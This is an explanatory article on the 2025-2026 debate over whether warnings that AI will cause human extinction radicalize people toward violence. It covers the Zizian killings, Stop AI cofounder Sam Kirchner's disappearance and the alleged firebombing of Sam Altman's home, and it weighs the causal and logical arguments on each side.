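# The 2025 dispute over whether warnings of AI extinction incite violence

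## What happened: the Zizian killings and Sam Kirchner's break with Stop AI

In 2025, two sets of events in the United States started an argument over whether telling people that artificial intelligence will kill everyone drives some of them to violence. The first was a string of deaths that police and reporters linked to the Zizians, a small group with roots in the San Francisco Bay Area. The second came in November, when Sam Kirchner, a cofounder of the protest group Stop AI, disappeared after he allegedly assaulted a fellow member and reports emerged that he might attack staff at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. Critics of AI-safety activism, some of them in the AI industry, said the warnings lead to violence. Most AI-safety advocates rejected the charge, though some shared part of the concern. An attack on the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, revived the argument in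 April 2026.

The warnings come from a belief in AI doom, the view that AI much more capable than humans would probably kill everyone or permanently disempower humanity. People who hold this view argue that nobody knows how to give such a system aims that are reliably safe for humans, and that a system with other aims could outmaneuver anyone who tried to stop it. "Doomer" is a mostly hostile label for them. Milder versions of the concern extend well into the AI industry. Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI* reports that Altman backed a May 2023 statement on AI risk from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit.

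Much of the case for AI doom comes from the rationalists, a community that grew up around Eliezer Yudkowsky's writings on reasoning and AI risk. Rationalists try to reason explicitly, often in probabilities, and to take a conclusion seriously even when it sounds strange. They overlap with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and funds much AI-safety work. Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, a play on that name, is an online movement whose supporters want AI developed as fast as possible and think the extinction fears are unfounded. Accelerationists were among those who blamed the fears for violence.

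### The Zizian cases

Outsiders coined the name "Zizians" for the group around Jack LaSota, a blogger who goes by Ziz. LaSota came to the Bay Area in 2016 to study the dangers that AI might pose and won a following with radical ideas about AI, veganism and other subjects, according to Courthouse News' *Judge continues trial of two radical ‘Zizian’ followers for attempted murder* (2025). The group broke with the rationalists and stayed small, with roughly ten known members by Courthouse News' count. LaSota's lawyers say that their client rejects the name and denies that the friends formed a cult.

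The first of the six people to die was a member, Emma Borhanian. In 2022 Borhanian, Suri Dao and Alexander Leatham were living in converted box trucks on a lot in Vallejo, California, where they rented space from Curtis Lind, and the sheriff's office was about to evict them. According to prosecutors, Dao asked Lind for help with a leak two days before the eviction, and someone struck Lind on the head as he bent down. He came to with a shattered skull and a sword through his torso, and the three tenants were standing over him with knives. Lind drew a gun, killed Borhanian and wounded Leatham. Prosecutors charged Dao and Leatham with the attempted murder of Lind and the murder of Borhanian, on the theory that they were responsible for the death even though Lind fired the shot. Dao's lawyer says that Dao is not guilty. The Washington Examiner's *‘Zizian’ suspect to represent self at trial* (2026)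 reports that Leatham has shouted in court that Lind murdered Borhanian.

The next two deaths came on December 31 of that year, at the home of Richard and Rita Zajko, aged 72 and 69, in Chester Heights, Pennsylvania. A neighbor's doorbell camera recorded a car pulling up at about 11:29 p.m. and, two minutes later, a voice shouting what sounds like "Mom". Troopers found the couple on January 2, both shot in the head. Their daughter Michelle Zajko, a member of LaSota's group then living in Vermont, had been estranged from them for about a year, and Rita Zajko had sent a text a few hours before the shooting to try to reconcile. Police questioned the daughter and later held her briefly at a Pennsylvania hotel. They charged LaSota, who was staying at the same hotel, with obstructing the investigation and disorderly conduct.

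On June 24, 2026, three and a half years after the deaths, the Delaware County district attorney, Tanner Rouse, announced two counts of first-degree murder against Michelle Zajko. Keays (2026), in *Zizian member tied to border patrol agent killing in Vermont now charged*, quotes Rouse as "very certain" that Zajko was in the house and arranged the deaths, but Rouse conceded that investigators had no "smoking gun" and did not know who the accomplices were. Zajko denies any part in the deaths, and wrote in a 2025 letter quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), "My friends and I aren't a murder cult". In court filings, Michelle Zajko has suggested that Richard Zajko might have killed his wife and then himself. Troopers recovered two shell casings near the bodies but no firearm.

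Lind survived the 2022 attack and was due to testify against Dao and Leatham. In January 2025, at 82, he died of stab wounds in Vallejo. Prosecutors charged Maximilian Snyder, a 22-year-old data scientist, with his murder and said the motive was to stop Lind from testifying, according to NBC Bay Area's *Man connected with Bay Area cult-like group Zizians appears in Vallejo court*. Court records connected Snyder to Teresa Youngblut, a computer science student and a suspect in the next case. The two had applied for a marriage license in Washington state the previous November, according to Open Vallejo's *Suspects in killings of Vallejo witness, Vermont Border Patrol agent connected* (2025).

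On January 20, 2025, days after Lind's death, Border Patrol agent David Maland pulled over a car that Youngblut was driving on Interstate 91 in Coventry, Vermont. Federal prosecutors accuse Youngblut of opening fire on Maland, who died. Another agent wounded Youngblut and killed the passenger, Felix Bauckholt, who also belonged to the group. Youngblut has pleaded not guilty to murder. Authorities say Zajko supplied guns for the shootout, but the federal charge in Vermont accuses Zajko only of lying to a gun dealer. Zajko claims that Youngblut is innocent and that the authorities are holding the others to keep them from proving it.

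The familiar figure of six deaths, which Courthouse News described as "six murders", includes two Zizians. One was shot by the man whom members of the group had allegedly just attacked, and the other by a federal agent. Prosecutors hold members of the group directly responsible for killing the other four people: the Zajkos, Lind and Maland.

On February 16, 2025, Maryland state police arrested LaSota, Zajko and a third member, Daniel Blank, after a landowner near Frostburg complained about strangers camping in box trucks. By early 2026, seven members were in jail in three states, awaiting trial, according to WHYY's *A year after border agent’s killing, 7 Zizians fight criminal charges* (2026). The table lists each member's charges and the latest reported status of their case.

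| Defendant | Charges | Latest reported state |
|---|---|---|
| Suri Dao | Attempted murder of Lind; murder over Borhanian's death (California) | On hold in early 2026 while the court examined Dao's competency to stand trial |
| Alexander Leatham | The same charges as Dao | In January 2026 the judge moved the trial to August 2026 |
| Maximilian Snyder | Murder of Lind (California) | Awaiting trial in early 2026 |
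| Teresa Youngblut | Murder of Maland (federal, Vermont) | Not-guilty plea; possible death penalty; in September 2026 the judge set a further hearing for November 23 |
| Michelle Zajko | Murder of Richard and Rita Zajko, conspiracy and burglary (Pennsylvania); false statements to buy guns (federal, Vermont); gun, drug and trespassing charges (Maryland) | All pending in June 2026 |
| Jack LaSota | Possessing guns as a fugitive (federal, Maryland); gun, drug and trespassing charges (Maryland); obstruction and disorderly conduct (Pennsylvania) | Maryland cases pending in June 2026, with a competency evaluation under way |
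| Daniel Blank | Gun, drug and trespassing charges (Maryland) | Pending in June 2026 |

As of June 2026, LaSota, whom the authorities describe as the group's leader, faced no homicide charge, according to an Associated Press report carried by the San Mateo Daily Journal. The federal case against LaSota has barely progressed since March, when the defense lawyer told the court that LaSota might be mentally unfit for trial and Judge James Bredar ordered an evaluation (CP24, 2026). The Vermont case has moved little faster. *‘If you can’t do it, I’ll do it’* (Keays, 2026) describes a September 28 hearing that was the first in more than a year. At that hearing, Judge Christina Reiss said that the government was handing over its evidence too slowly and that she would supervise the process herself.

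### What AI had to do with the killings

Very little in the prosecutors' accounts concerns AI. Lind was attacked in 2022 on the eve of an eviction, and prosecutors allege that he was later killed to silence him as a witness. Rouse said it was hard to speculate about why anyone killed the Zajkos. Nobody has publicly explained what Youngblut was doing in Vermont, where the shooting began with a traffic stop that Maland made. Nobody trying to slow down AI would choose a landlord, a couple at home and a border agent as targets. City Journal and The Atlantic disagree about much else in this dispute, but both wrote that the killings appear to have no connection with AI activism or AI development.

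The group's connection to AI risk lies in its members' backgrounds. LaSota came to California because of AI risk, and the group grew out of a community where it was a central subject. Several members had worked in computing or studied it. The Associated Press describes them as people who appear to share radical beliefs about veganism, animal rights and AI, among other subjects. Open Vallejo reported that Snyder and Youngblut seemed to follow an ideology whose adherents call it "vegan Sith", after the villains of *Star Wars*. Courthouse News called the group an "enigmatic anti-AI group", which makes the deaths sound like part of a campaign against the technology. Nothing in the charges supports that. Whether habits of mind from the rationalist world helped shape the group is a separate question, and harder to settle from court records.

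### Stop AI and PauseAI

Kirchner's case has a much more direct connection, since he allegedly threatened employees of an AI company that he had been protesting against for nearly two years.

He began alongside a more cautious movement. Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch entrepreneur, founded PauseAI in 2023 to call for a temporary halt to the training of the most powerful general AI systems, an idea he took from an open letter by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit. Its American organization, PauseAI US, is led by Holly Elmore, who used to work in animal welfare. On February 12, 2024, PauseAI US held a protest outside OpenAI's San Francisco offices together with Kirchner, who was then organizing under the name "No AGI". (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means roughly an AI that can do whatever a person can do with their mind.)

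PauseAI US says Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter split from PauseAI over breaking the law. The two men wanted to chain themselves to OpenAI's doors and block the way out, and when PauseAI's leaders would not allow it, they founded Stop AI in 2024 to do it themselves. Stop AI also wants a permanent worldwide ban on superintelligence rather than a pause. PauseAI US requires its volunteers to sign an agreement to obey the law and refrain from violence. Organizers check the signs at its protests and have rejected some, and they don't allow even a picture of blood. One volunteer is assigned to keep the sidewalk clear.

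Stop AI chose civil disobedience. In February 2025 police arrested three of its protesters, including Reichstadter, for blocking the doors of OpenAI's offices, and in September Reichstadter joined a hunger strike outside AI companies. In the fall a man from the San Francisco public defender's office walked onto a stage where Altman was speaking and served him with a subpoena for the protesters' trial. All of this was disruptive and some of it was illegal, but the group professed nonviolence throughout.

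Stop AI was also at the edge of the AI-safety world and on bad terms with most of the people its critics would later group it with. Transformer describes a Stop AI protester jumping on stage at an effective altruism conference to abuse the speaker and the audience, and says the group attacked Yudkowsky on social media. One of its best-known supporters was Émile Torres, a fierce critic of effective altruism and of Yudkowsky. Earlier in 2025, Torres had warned that members of that community might start to talk about using force against AI.

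Besides extinction, Kirchner feared losing his purpose to AI, which could happen without anyone dying. In a 2024 press release he said that he would find "life not worth living" if AI replaced humans in making scientific discoveries and took over their jobs.

### Kirchner in November 2025

Kirchner's break with Stop AI came in the week of November 21, 2025. Stop AI said publicly that he had assaulted another member, Matthew Hall, who refused to give him access to the group's funds. According to press reports, Kirchner also said that "the nonviolence ship has sailed for me", and Stop AI confirmed in general terms that he had made remarks renouncing nonviolence. Members who met him later on the day of the alleged assault say he accepted responsibility and agreed to acknowledge publicly what he had done.

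Stop AI kept Kirchner away from its money, expelled him and told the police he might be a danger to AI developers. Its members were still in touch with him on the evening of Thursday, November 20, and did not think then that he posed an immediate threat. On Friday morning they found his West Oakland home unlocked and Kirchner gone. He posted on social media that he was no longer part of Stop AI, and he missed a court date.

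Just before 11 a.m. that Friday, someone called 911 about a man allegedly making threats near OpenAI's offices in San Francisco's Mission Bay district. WIRED reported the company's response without naming Kirchner. A member of the communications team wrote on Slack that a man from Stop AI "has expressed interest in causing physical harm to OpenAI employees" and had been on the premises before. The team circulated three pictures of him. In the afternoon the company told its San Francisco staff to stay inside, and advised them to take off their badges when they left and to avoid clothes with the OpenAI logo. A senior member of the security team wrote that there was no sign of "active threat activity", and no attack took place.

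Accounts differ on how serious the danger was. In a bulletin, San Francisco police cited callers who said Kirchner had threatened to kill people. Hall, whom he had allegedly assaulted, knew of no direct threat, and Stop AI said it was "unaware of any specific threat". These accounts can all be true, since Kirchner may have said things to the callers that he did not say to his former colleagues. But they may not be independent. Stop AI had itself contacted the police and the security departments of the large AI companies, so some of the alarm on Friday could have started with its own warning and grown as that warning was passed on.

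The accounts of a weapon also differ. Stop AI wrote that Hall feared Kirchner "might procure a weapon", but that the group had not believed he owned one or had the means to get one. City Journal wrote that he had wanted the money to buy a weapon. Transformer summarized the Stop AI statement as saying that the other member had stopped Kirchner "from trying to buy weapons", although the statement described only a fear that he might get one. On a police scanner recording from Friday, an officer or dispatcher said that he may already have bought weapons and meant to go on to other OpenAI sites. Stop AI's account is the mildest, and it comes from the people who dealt with him that week. They had a reason to play the matter down, since he was their cofounder, but a group intent on doing so would probably not have called the police on him.

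Stop AI and PauseAI US both responded publicly within days. Stop AI disavowed Kirchner's actions "in the strongest possible terms" and repeated its commitment to nonviolence, including toward the people building superintelligence. The group ended its statement by asking Kirchner to let it know he was safe and telling him that, as far as it knew, he had not yet done anything he could not come back from. The last words were "We will NEVER pause. We WILL win." On the Effective Altruism Forum, where a reader had posted the statement, one commenter called that ending "really inappropriate" on a day when hundreds of people had reason to fear for their safety, and added that Kirchner's time working on AI issues had to be over. PauseAI US condemned violence and threats "categorically", said that it had not worked with Stop AI since the group's founding, and disclosed the joint protest of February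 2024. Torres also denounced Kirchner's actions.

With Kirchner gone, no court has tested the allegation of assault or the reports of threats. The Wall Street Journal still described him as missing in July 2026.

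## Does warning of extinction radicalize people?

Radicalization is the process by which a person comes to accept or use violence for a cause. The critics say that warnings of AI doom start this process in some listeners. In their account, when a speaker says that AI will almost certainly kill everyone soon, some listeners panic or feel that they personally have to act. If they expect everyone to be dead in a few years anyway, the prospect of a criminal record or a lost career deters them less, and a few turn to violence. This is a claim about cause and effect, so it could be true even if every speaker condemned violence.

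### Who made the charge

A year before Kirchner disappeared, in early December 2024, Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher who writes the newsletter *AI Panic*, asked on Twitter, "Is the StopAI movement creating the next Unabomber?" The Unabomber, Theodore Kaczynski, killed three people in a bombing campaign of nearly twenty years against modern technology. After the OpenAI lockdown, Weiss-Blatt argued in Techdirt's *Radicalized Anti-AI Activist Should Be A Wake Up Call For Doomer Rhetoric* that talk of imminent doom creates conditions in which vulnerable people "could be dangerously radicalized", much as earlier doomsday movements did.

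Most of the evidence in the essay comes from Stop AI's own statements. Kirchner said on a podcast in October 2024 that he didn't care about his criminal record, since everyone might soon be dead. A month earlier, his cofounder, Guido Reichstadter, had written that if the world took precautions against AGI developers in proportion to the danger, "many would have a bullet put through their head".

City Journal, the magazine of the free-market Manhattan Institute, put less weight on the message alone. The warning signs it described were a disaffected young person, preoccupied with abstract risks and sure of being right, in a community that keeps raising the moral stakes. It saw a similar pattern among the most extreme climate activists. It credited Stop AI for going to the police, but also called Kirchner "an actual would-be assassin", which went well beyond the established facts.

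The argument was bitter before the lockdown. Eleven days earlier, on November 10, 2025, Roytburg (2025) reported in *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* that David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, was blaming a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of wealthy donors for Americans' distrust of the technology. Sacks was complaining about public opinion, not violence, and cited Weiss-Blatt's research on who pays for AI-safety groups.

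Some people close to the activists shared part of the worry, including Torres, who had earlier warned about effective altruists. Remmelt Ellen, an activist who worked with Stop AI, was also worried, but said many people who expect extinction soon would never consider violence.

### How well Kirchner's case fits

Stop AI's message was as stark as the critics said. One slogan was "AI Will Kill Us All", and according to City Journal the group's website gave its purpose as preventing human extinction "in 1-3 years". PauseAI's message is less absolute. *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026) describes a 2024 documentary in which Holly Elmore of PauseAI US holds up a sign reading "Humanity can't survive smarter-than-human AI". That warning is frightening, but it applies only if someone builds such an AI. A listener who believes it has a reason to lobby Congress, which may seem less worthwhile to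 someone who thinks everyone will be dead in a year or two.

The fear plainly motivated Kirchner. He told an interviewer that preventing the deaths of loved ones and of all humanity was "the primary emotional thing driving us". It also seems to have made him less afraid of punishment, but for more than a year he acted on that by blocking doors and getting arrested, as people who practice civil disobedience generally do. Stop AI accuses him of violence against a colleague who would not give him money, and nobody has reported that he attacked anyone at an AI company. It is also a little odd to treat him as a listener radicalized by the message, since he had been helping to spread it for nearly two years.

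Kirchner's case supports the claim that extinction warnings can cause fear and a sense of duty, and gives some support to the claim that they weaken restraints. It doesn't show that the warnings led to an attack. People died in the Zizian cases, but little evidence suggests that fear of AI was the reason.

### Beliefs and group dynamics among the Zizians

Weiss-Blatt nonetheless counted the Zizians as a "murder cult" of doomers. Ozy Brennan's *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?* (2025) is a better guide to what went on among them. Brennan, a rationalist, interviewed ten people who had been associated with troubled groups in or near the community, including the Zizians and Leverage Research. Leverage tried to build a complete theory of psychology and broke up into factions that fought each other with occult rituals.

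Academics who study such groups often treat the beliefs as secondary to manipulation by a leader, threats, or isolation and lack of sleep. Most of Brennan's interviewees disagreed. They thought that isolation had made things worse but that the beliefs were the main cause.

Brennan argues that the belief that mattered among the Zizians was about decision theory, the study of how a rational agent should choose. They held an obscure version that says you should always escalate when someone threatens you. The usual reasoning for such a rule is that nobody bothers to threaten a person who never backs down. Brennan traces the group's alleged violence to this rule, which members had defended for years beforehand. Maximilian Snyder, whom prosecutors accuse of killing Curtis Lind, seems to have had little contact with LaSota apart from reading LaSota's blog. If he did it, a leader's day-to-day control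 can't explain it. This partly supports the critics, because it suggests that someone can pick up a dangerous idea just by reading. But the idea was a rule about threats, and someone could hold it without any view on AI.

In Brennan's account, AI plays a less direct role. Members of these groups felt that the fate of humanity depended on what they did, which made small events seem enormously important. An interviewee who knew the Zizians described this as "a story in which they matter". The interviewee thought it also made big things seem ordinary, so that a gunfight with the police could feel like an argument about who had washed the dishes. Belief in AI doom could have contributed to the killings in this way without giving anyone a motive for them.

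The same belief affected other people very differently, evidently in large part because of what they did all day and with whom. Mike Blume was depressed, lonely and unemployed when he moved into a rationalist group house, and he got himself out of bed by thinking that the future of the universe depended on it. The people around him helped him learn practical skills, and he is now a programmer who gives money to AI-safety and global health charities. At Leverage, too, teams with practical projects, such as starting a cryptocurrency, tended to do better than those that spent ten hours at a time analyzing one another's minds.

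Brennan calls any account of the Zizians "inherently speculative" because the group has no former members to interview. Abrams (2026) writes in *Less Apocalyptic Rhetoric Can Help Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence* that LaSota came to see AI as a threat to humanity and embraced violence to stop it, but the public charges don't support this.

### The attack on Sam Altman's home

The attack of April 2026 is a much stronger case for the critics. In the main account, the *Criminal Complaint* (2026), FBI agent Alexis Villalobos accuses Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, of throwing a lit Molotov cocktail at two neighboring San Francisco houses owned by Altman at about 3:37 a.m. on April 10. The top of a driveway gate caught fire, and nobody reported an injury. At about 5 a.m. he allegedly arrived at OpenAI's headquarters and struck the glass doors with a chair. Security staff said he told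 them he had come to burn the building down and kill anyone inside. Police arrested him there and recovered incendiary devices, a jug of kerosene, a lighter and a document.

The document had three parts. In "Your Last Warning", under his own name, the writer said that he had killed or tried to kill Altman, and that he had to "lead by example" if he was going to urge others to kill. He listed the names and addresses of people who appeared to be AI executives, board members and investors. Another part discussed "our impending extinction". The last part was a letter telling Altman, if he survived, to take it as a sign from the divine and redeem himself. Moreno-Gama appears to have emailed a similar text that day to people at his former college.

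Newsday (2026) reported that he worked part-time at a pizzeria and attended community college. He had been writing about extinction for some time. On Discord, a chat platform, he used the name "Butlerian Jihadist", after the war against thinking machines in the *Dune* novels, and called AI's trajectory "a race to the grave", according to eWeek's *Sam Altman Attack Suspect Warned AI Could 'Lead to Human Extinction'*. On December 3, 2025, he posted, "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act." Months before the attack, he reportedly suggested "Luigi'ing" CEOs in a podcast interview (Lubrano, *A Silent Escalation*, 2026), a reference to Luigi Mangione, whom prosecutors accuse of killing Brian Thompson, the chief executive of the insurer UnitedHealthcare, in December 2024.

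Some commentators called Moreno-Gama a PauseAI activist. PauseAI (2026) answered that he had joined its public Discord server about two years earlier, had posted 34 messages, and had no role in the organization. It said that none of the messages explicitly called for violence, though moderators had warned him about one they found ambiguous. The Decoder (2026) reported that PauseAI banned his account after the attack and that a moderator began deleting his messages as part of the standard ban procedure. Stop AI says that he also joined its public forum, introduced himself and asked, "Will speaking about violence get me banned?" Someone answered with a firm yes, and he stopped taking part.

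Federal prosecutors charged him with attempting to destroy property with explosives, which carries five to twenty years in prison, and with possessing an unregistered firearm, which under federal law includes incendiary devices. The state charges, which include attempted murder and attempted arson, carry possible sentences of 19 years to life. He has pleaded not guilty in the state case. In June, police suspected he might have had help and were trying to identify a young woman who had phoned his hotel to ask for a late checkout. Maxwell (2026), in *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack*, also reports that a housekeeper had found a gun in a room registered to him.

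His lawyers blame a mental health crisis. In April one of them, Diamond Ward, called the case "a property crime at best", according to Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says* (2026). At a hearing on July 8, the court heard that he had a diagnosis that could qualify him for diversion, in which a defendant receives treatment instead of ordinary prosecution, but the defense was not pursuing it for the time being. ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home appears* (2026) quotes Ward as saying he "needs care and not to be caged", and reports the defense's claim that he was in acute psychosis at the time. The judge set a preliminary hearing for August 19 to decide whether the evidence justifies a trial.

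The attack led some people in Silicon Valley to accuse AI's critics of inspiring political violence, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash* (2026). Weiss-Blatt told Goldman that young, anxious followers "can be radicalized by apocalyptic AI rhetoric, even without explicit calls for violence". PauseAI's reply that the suspect was never one of its activists doesn't answer this, because people can absorb a message without joining a group. If the allegations are true, he believed that extinction was coming, decided that he had to act, and targeted the head of an AI company. It is not known whether he would have been peaceful if he had never come across the idea.

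### Other explanations

If the defendant was psychotic, as the defense says, his illness may have been the main cause of the attack. The warnings could still have played a part, since people in psychosis often build delusions out of ideas that are already around them. He might have become violent anyway, and the warnings might only have led him to target Altman. That is a weaker claim than the critics make, because the warnings would have redirected violence without adding to it.

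The movement may instead attract people who are already in trouble. Brennan thinks that Yudkowsky's essays seem to promise readers a way to solve all their problems and help save humanity, and that this appeals most to people with serious problems. Many members of the troubled groups were mentally ill, traumatized or out of work. A community like that could have more crises than most even if its ideas harmed nobody. To find out whether the warnings harm people or attract those already in trouble, researchers would have to follow people from before they first heard the warnings, and neither side has produced such a study.

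The wider climate of political violence is another possible influence. Moreno-Gama reportedly took Mangione as his model, and the killing of Thompson had nothing to do with AI. In an Emerson College poll taken about a week after that killing, 41% of voters aged 18 to 29 called it completely or somewhat acceptable. One poll can't show that attitudes have changed. Still, a frightened young man in 2026 had a famous recent example of an attack on a chief executive, which many people his age had called acceptable.

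### The base-rate problem

Very few of the people who worry about AI have attacked anyone. Suppose that 190 million of the roughly 265 million adults in the United States are at least somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival, and that ten of them have committed or seriously threatened violence because of that concern. Ten is probably an overestimate, but even then the rate would be one in 19 million.

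Concern is much weaker than belief in AI doom, so suppose that only one in a thousand of those 190 million people really expects AI to kill everyone. Ten attackers among those 190,000 believers would be one in 19,000. If the police treated every believer as a future attacker, they would be wrong about 18,999 people for each one they got right, so the belief is close to useless for predicting who will be violent.

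Critics can accept all of this, because warnings could make attacks much more common and still leave them rare. Suppose two of the 190,000 would have attacked an AI company for some other reason even if they had never heard about extinction, and ten did so after hearing about it. The warnings would have made an attack five times as likely, and 189,990 believers would still be peaceful. Testing for such an effect would require comparing people who heard the warnings with similar people who didn't. Neither the number of peaceful believers nor an attacker's belief in AI doom provides that comparison, since anyone who attacks an AI executive for fear of extinction must already believe something like it.

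Abrams, a researcher at George Washington University's Program on Extremism, says that people who think the end is near become more willing to take extreme action. Abrams mentions a 2022 poll in which nearly 40% of Americans believed that they were living in the end times. That would be about 100 million adults, almost all of whom have taken no extreme action. The theory may still be right about a few of them, but the poll doesn't show that.

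There have been so few attacks that one more or less would greatly change the apparent rate. Days after the firebombing, Axios' *Sam Altman home attacks spark concern over AI-motivated violence* (2026) found "no clear trend of AI-related violence to date". Extinction warnings probably helped give one man a target and a sense of urgency, if the allegations against him are true, but nobody has shown that such warnings make violence more common overall.

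### Whether peaceful groups hold people back

Activists say their groups make violence less likely. PauseAI's *Respectful dialogue will create the conditions for an AI pause* describes the organization's approach as growing a peaceful movement and directing people's concern into it. Valerie Sizemore, one of five coleaders of Stop AI, told Goldman that nonviolent organizing matters more after the attack because it gives people "something other than violence to do". If that is right, shutting such groups down would leave people just as frightened, with fewer ways to act on their fear.

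The evidence for this is mixed. Both organizations enforced their rules against violence. PauseAI warned Moreno-Gama about a message, Stop AI told him that talk of violence would get him banned, and Stop AI expelled Kirchner and called the police. But such rules can keep a group peaceful by driving out people who want violence, without changing those people's minds. After Elmore expelled Kirchner and Reichstadter from PauseAI for wanting to break the law, they founded a more confrontational group. Kirchner vanished within days of his break with Stop AI, and Moreno-Gama had gone quiet on its forum months before the firebombing. Brennan advises people to keep up ordinary friendships with anyone whose group is going wrong. That might do more good than a ban, but it would be hard for activists who have just accused a man of assault.

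### Research on anti-technology extremism

Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, sees the attack on Altman's home as another step in a quiet escalation over about fifteen years. Anti-technology extremists believe that technology threatens people's livelihoods, identity, or survival, so extinction is only one of their grievances. Lubrano lists other incidents from around the same time. Someone fired shots in Indianapolis, reportedly over plans for a data center. An anarchist cell allegedly sabotaged electrical facilities near Bourges in France and cut the power to arms factories. Earlier in the year, a group called Vulkangruppe burned power cables in Berlin and left thousands of people without electricity. Lubrano doesn't connect any of these incidents to a prediction that AI will kill everyone. Violence against technology doesn't depend on such predictions,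 so it is a mistake to blame the warnings for all of it.

It is hard to say how fast this violence is growing. Lubrano points out that nobody has compiled a comprehensive global database of such attacks, and that existing records often misclassify them. Even Kaczynski often appears as an environmentalist. The escalation Lubrano describes is therefore based on known cases rather than a full count.

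Lubrano told Goldman that it would be wrong to blame violence on the mere existence of activist groups. He thinks dismissing or repressing peaceful critics could make things worse, and gives the example of the Luddites, English textile workers who turned to violence in the 19th century after nobody listened to their complaints about new machinery.

Abrams is closer to the critics and thinks that apocalyptic talk about AI "may be worsening" a real trend. Abrams compares it to the rhetoric of the Islamic State, which has used a vision of the end of the world to justify its brutality and create urgency among its followers. But Abrams also says that the leaders of the AI industry have often led this kind of talk. Elon Musk has called AI a "fundamental existential risk for human civilization", and Altman told a Senate subcommittee about his worst fears for the technology. A person could therefore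 come to fear extinction from AI by listening to the people who build it, not only to activists.

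## Does believing in AI doom logically justify violence?

Some critics argue that anyone who really believes in AI doom should, to be consistent, approve of violence against the people building AI. This is separate from the claim that warnings radicalize people. Weiss-Blatt, who makes that causal claim, told Goldman that Holly Elmore is "never advocating violence, but is raising the stakes about doom". Someone could agree with that and still think that a listener who turned to violence had reasoned badly. The belief might also justify violence even if no believer ever acted on it.

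### The argument and who makes it

The argument has three premises:

1. Building superintelligence will probably kill everyone.
2. It is permissible to harm a few people to save everyone.
3. Violence against AI developers would lower the risk.

If all three are true, the critics say, such violence is justified.

Few of the people who argue this way mention the third premise. In *The attacks on Sam Altman are a warning for the AI world*, Feiner reports that after the attack on Altman's home in April 2026, Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, called it "the logical outcome of 'If we build it everyone dies'" on X. Krishnan was referring to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He added that "doomers" could not rely only on having condemned violence as irrational. He didn't spell out the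 steps in his reasoning, and by "logical outcome" he may have meant only a predictable one, which would be the causal claim again.

Dossier's *AI Doomers Built a Radical Ideology* attributes to most AI-safety advocates a utilitarian ethics, which judges acts by the total good or harm they do. On that view, preventing a larger harm can justify a more extreme response, so the article concludes that the movement has "no logical ceiling on justified action". It challenges advocates to say what they would do if persuasion and democratic politics failed. But a person can accept the prediction of AI doom without being a utilitarian.

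Others told advocates to act on their beliefs or admit that they didn't hold them. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who shares the fear of extinction, collected such posts from X in *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable* (2026). One user wrote that if AI leaders were likely to cause extinction, "assassinations are clearly justified". Another wrote, "Have the courage of your convictions or STFU". Mowshowitz calls this a trap because advocates become a menace if they support violence and can be ignored as frauds if they condemn it.

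Many critics argue that the first premise must be false because believing it would justify violence, which is unacceptable. But a false conclusion shows only that at least one premise of a valid argument is false, not which one. Whether a superintelligence would kill everyone depends on how such systems work and whether anyone can control them, not on what a believer might do about it. Accelerationists have other reasons for rejecting the first premise, but people who accept it have to reject one of the other two.

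### Would violence lower the risk?

Soares and Yudkowsky reject the third premise. "High stakes don't transform bad strategies into good ones", Soares wrote in a post that Mowshowitz quotes. Yudkowsky made a longer argument three days after the attack, in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026). He argues that a ban on superintelligence has to work everywhere, because a system built in Iceland could kill people in California. Stopping one person or company wouldn't achieve that. If Demis Hassabis tried to shut down Google DeepMind, which he runs, Google would replace him. If a government ruined one AI company, its rivals would buy the chips.

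Yudkowsky contrasts this with causes in which partial success counts. Someone who stops one coal plant has prevented some warming, and an abortion opponent who gets a state to outlaw abortion may have prevented a thousand a year. But shutting down 5% of AI research wouldn't save 5% of humanity, he argues, because everyone would still die, only slightly later. He compares violence to killing puppies to cure a child's cancer, which wouldn't work however sure the parent was of the diagnosis.

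The comparison is too easy. One commenter pointed out that whoever attacked Altman's home probably saw him as a cause of the danger, whereas nobody thinks puppies cause cancer. A slight delay might also be worth something. Another commenter, writing about lawful local campaigns, argued that a few extra months could give governments time to pass laws or researchers time to make AI safer, and PauseAI's whole program assumes that delay is valuable. So Yudkowsky shows that an attack wouldn't save the world, but to show that it couldn't lower the risk a little, he also needs the claim that violence harms the cause.

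He does make that claim, as do most advocates. *Rejecting Violence as an AI Safety Strategy* lists many ways an attack could increase the danger. A worldwide agreement needs China, whose government doesn't tolerate violence by private groups and might refuse to deal with anyone connected to the movement. Governments might move decisions about AI into secret security agencies. Companies could use the threat as a reason to cancel outside audits and silence employees who raise concerns, and frightened executives might hurry to finish their work. These predictions are plausible, but the post offers no measurements to support them.

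In 2025, one advocate phoned AI companies to warn their security teams about Kirchner. After the attack on Altman's home, the advocate wrote that violence would discredit the movement, give governments an excuse to suppress dissent and make international cooperation harder. The advocate cited research by Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan, whose book on civil resistance was popular among Stop AI's members. Their research suggests that nonviolent movements generally do better than violent ones. But the advocate conceded that the movements they studied sought independence or a change of regime, and that it was unclear how far the finding applied to a campaign for a single policy.

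The same advocate counted attacks on property as violence, partly because they can escalate and because anyone who sets fire to a building risks hurting people. The advocate suspected that movements usually turn violent in response to violent repression, and less often because of their beliefs, but acknowledged exceptions. People who bombed abortion clinics said they were preventing the murder of unborn children, an argument much like the one critics attribute to believers in AI doom. Yet most people who think abortion is murder have never attacked a clinic, and few critics would call them all insincere.

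The advocate also insisted that the danger from AI was a fact, not a violent ideology. A commenter replied that people with dangerous ideologies also regard their core beliefs as facts. That seems right, so advocates can't answer the charge just by being right about AI, and also have to say what a person may do about the danger.

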